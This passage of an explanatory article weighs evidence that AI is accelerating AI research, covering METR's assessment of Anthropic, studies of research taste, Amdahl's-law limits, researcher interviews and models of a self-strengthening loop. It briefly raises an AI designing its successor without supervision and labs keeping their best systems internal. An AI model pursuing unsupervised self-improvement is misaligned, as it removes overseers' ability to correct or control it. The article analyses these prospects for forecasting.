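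If a company got this gain in all its research, it would be like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, that would make software progress about 45 per cent faster, and the compute bottleneck would be less severe than it looks.

Salvaggio describes an August 2026 study in which an AI tried to answer the questions in unpublished NeurIPS papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected its attempts. Salvaggio notes that the AI had continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

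Both results can be right, because the two studies measure different things. TasteVal rewards people and models for learning a lot from limited compute, on tasks whose outcome the organisers can score. In the other study, paper authors judged whole pieces of research, which one serious mistake can spoil even if most of the choices are good. If a project has ten important decisions and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses individual experiments better than an expert could still fail most projects if it doesn't notice when to abandon one.

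The human standards also differ. The experts in TasteVal were working on somebody else's tasks, while the authors in the other study knew their own questions thoroughly, had already answered them, and may have been too hard on an approach that differed from theirs. If ability doubles every few months, even a short time between the models in the two studies could also explain part of the difference in results. Still, the models seem to be weak at judging when to give up, and that would matter a great deal for an AI that designs its successor without supervision.

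In Anthropic's account, Favaro and Clark reply that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas arrive years apart. They think progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people could set directions while Claude did everything else. But the human share of the work would limit the speedup. If setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and Claude does the rest instantly, then by Amdahl's law the work goes at most 20 times as fast. That would be a large gain, but progress could keep speeding up only if the human share kept shrinking. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, since its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

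### Discoveries, and what researchers expect

Another approach is to count discoveries. METR lists an August 2026 study in which Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to look for changes in the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This method doesn't rely on people's sense of their own productivity, or on benchmarks, which companies may train their models to pass. Its main weakness is that AI companies keep many of their best training methods secret, so discovery could speed up inside them without appearing in public records. Faster discovery in mathematics might also only reflect how easily a computer can check a proof.

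For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar gradual change, in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects by itself. One expected tools that would multiply their programming speed by five. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff were already reporting a fourfold gain in output.

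The researchers agreed much less about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, because they see unreleased models and internal results, but they also work for firms whose plans depend on rapid progress. The sample also isn't representative. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

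Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best research systems for internal use. METR's assessment shows how this can make progress harder to measure from public models alone. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. The scores of its unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

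### A one-time gain or a strengthening loop

A company that gets a useful new tool may make one sudden gain and then return to its old pace. It may work permanently at a faster pace. Or the tool may help it build a better tool, so that the pace keeps rising. Suppose a company's index score used to rise by 15 points a year. After a new AI arrives, the gains could go like this:

| Half-year | One-time jump | Lasting doubling | Strengthening loop |
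|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 15 | 36 |

After a year, the totals are 22.5, 30 and 35 points, or 1.5, 2 and 2.3 times what the company would have gained at its old pace. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three ratios, so a first-year ratio can't distinguish between these patterns. The individual scores are more informative. Mowshowitz notes that the newer models' scores make a jump with no lasting change in pace unlikely. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

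The data therefore favour a lasting increase in Anthropic's pace, probably with a good deal of help from AI. They don't show that the pace is still rising, because METR fitted a single straight line to all the data after October 2025, which can't show whether the slope got steeper over that period.

Cotra argues that even a lasting doubling of the rate of progress would be a sign that AI's help was growing. Ideas get harder to find, so a one-time boost to researchers should wear off. Suppose that in Jones's equation *λ* and *β* are both 0.5, and that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year. If a new tool doubled the rate of progress once and then got no better, the rate would fall to 1.4 times the old one after a year and 1.2 times after two. The tool would have to keep improving to hold progress at double the old rate.

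This is a good reason to take a sustained doubling seriously. However, one year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish a steady doubling from one that is slowly fading, and faster growth in research compute could also maintain the pace for a while. Growing help from AI would also not be enough by itself to make the acceleration self-sustaining. In July, Cunningham and colleagues put the gain in research productivity at about 9 per cent per index point, below their rough threshold of 15 per cent for self-sustaining acceleration, though they made that comparison before METR's assessment.

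Cotra thinks the process could compound extremely quickly and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But that is a judgement about what could happen, and Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined. Anthropic's next few models should score above the line METR drew through the last year's scores if the loop is strengthening, and should start to fall below it if AI gave the company a single large boost.
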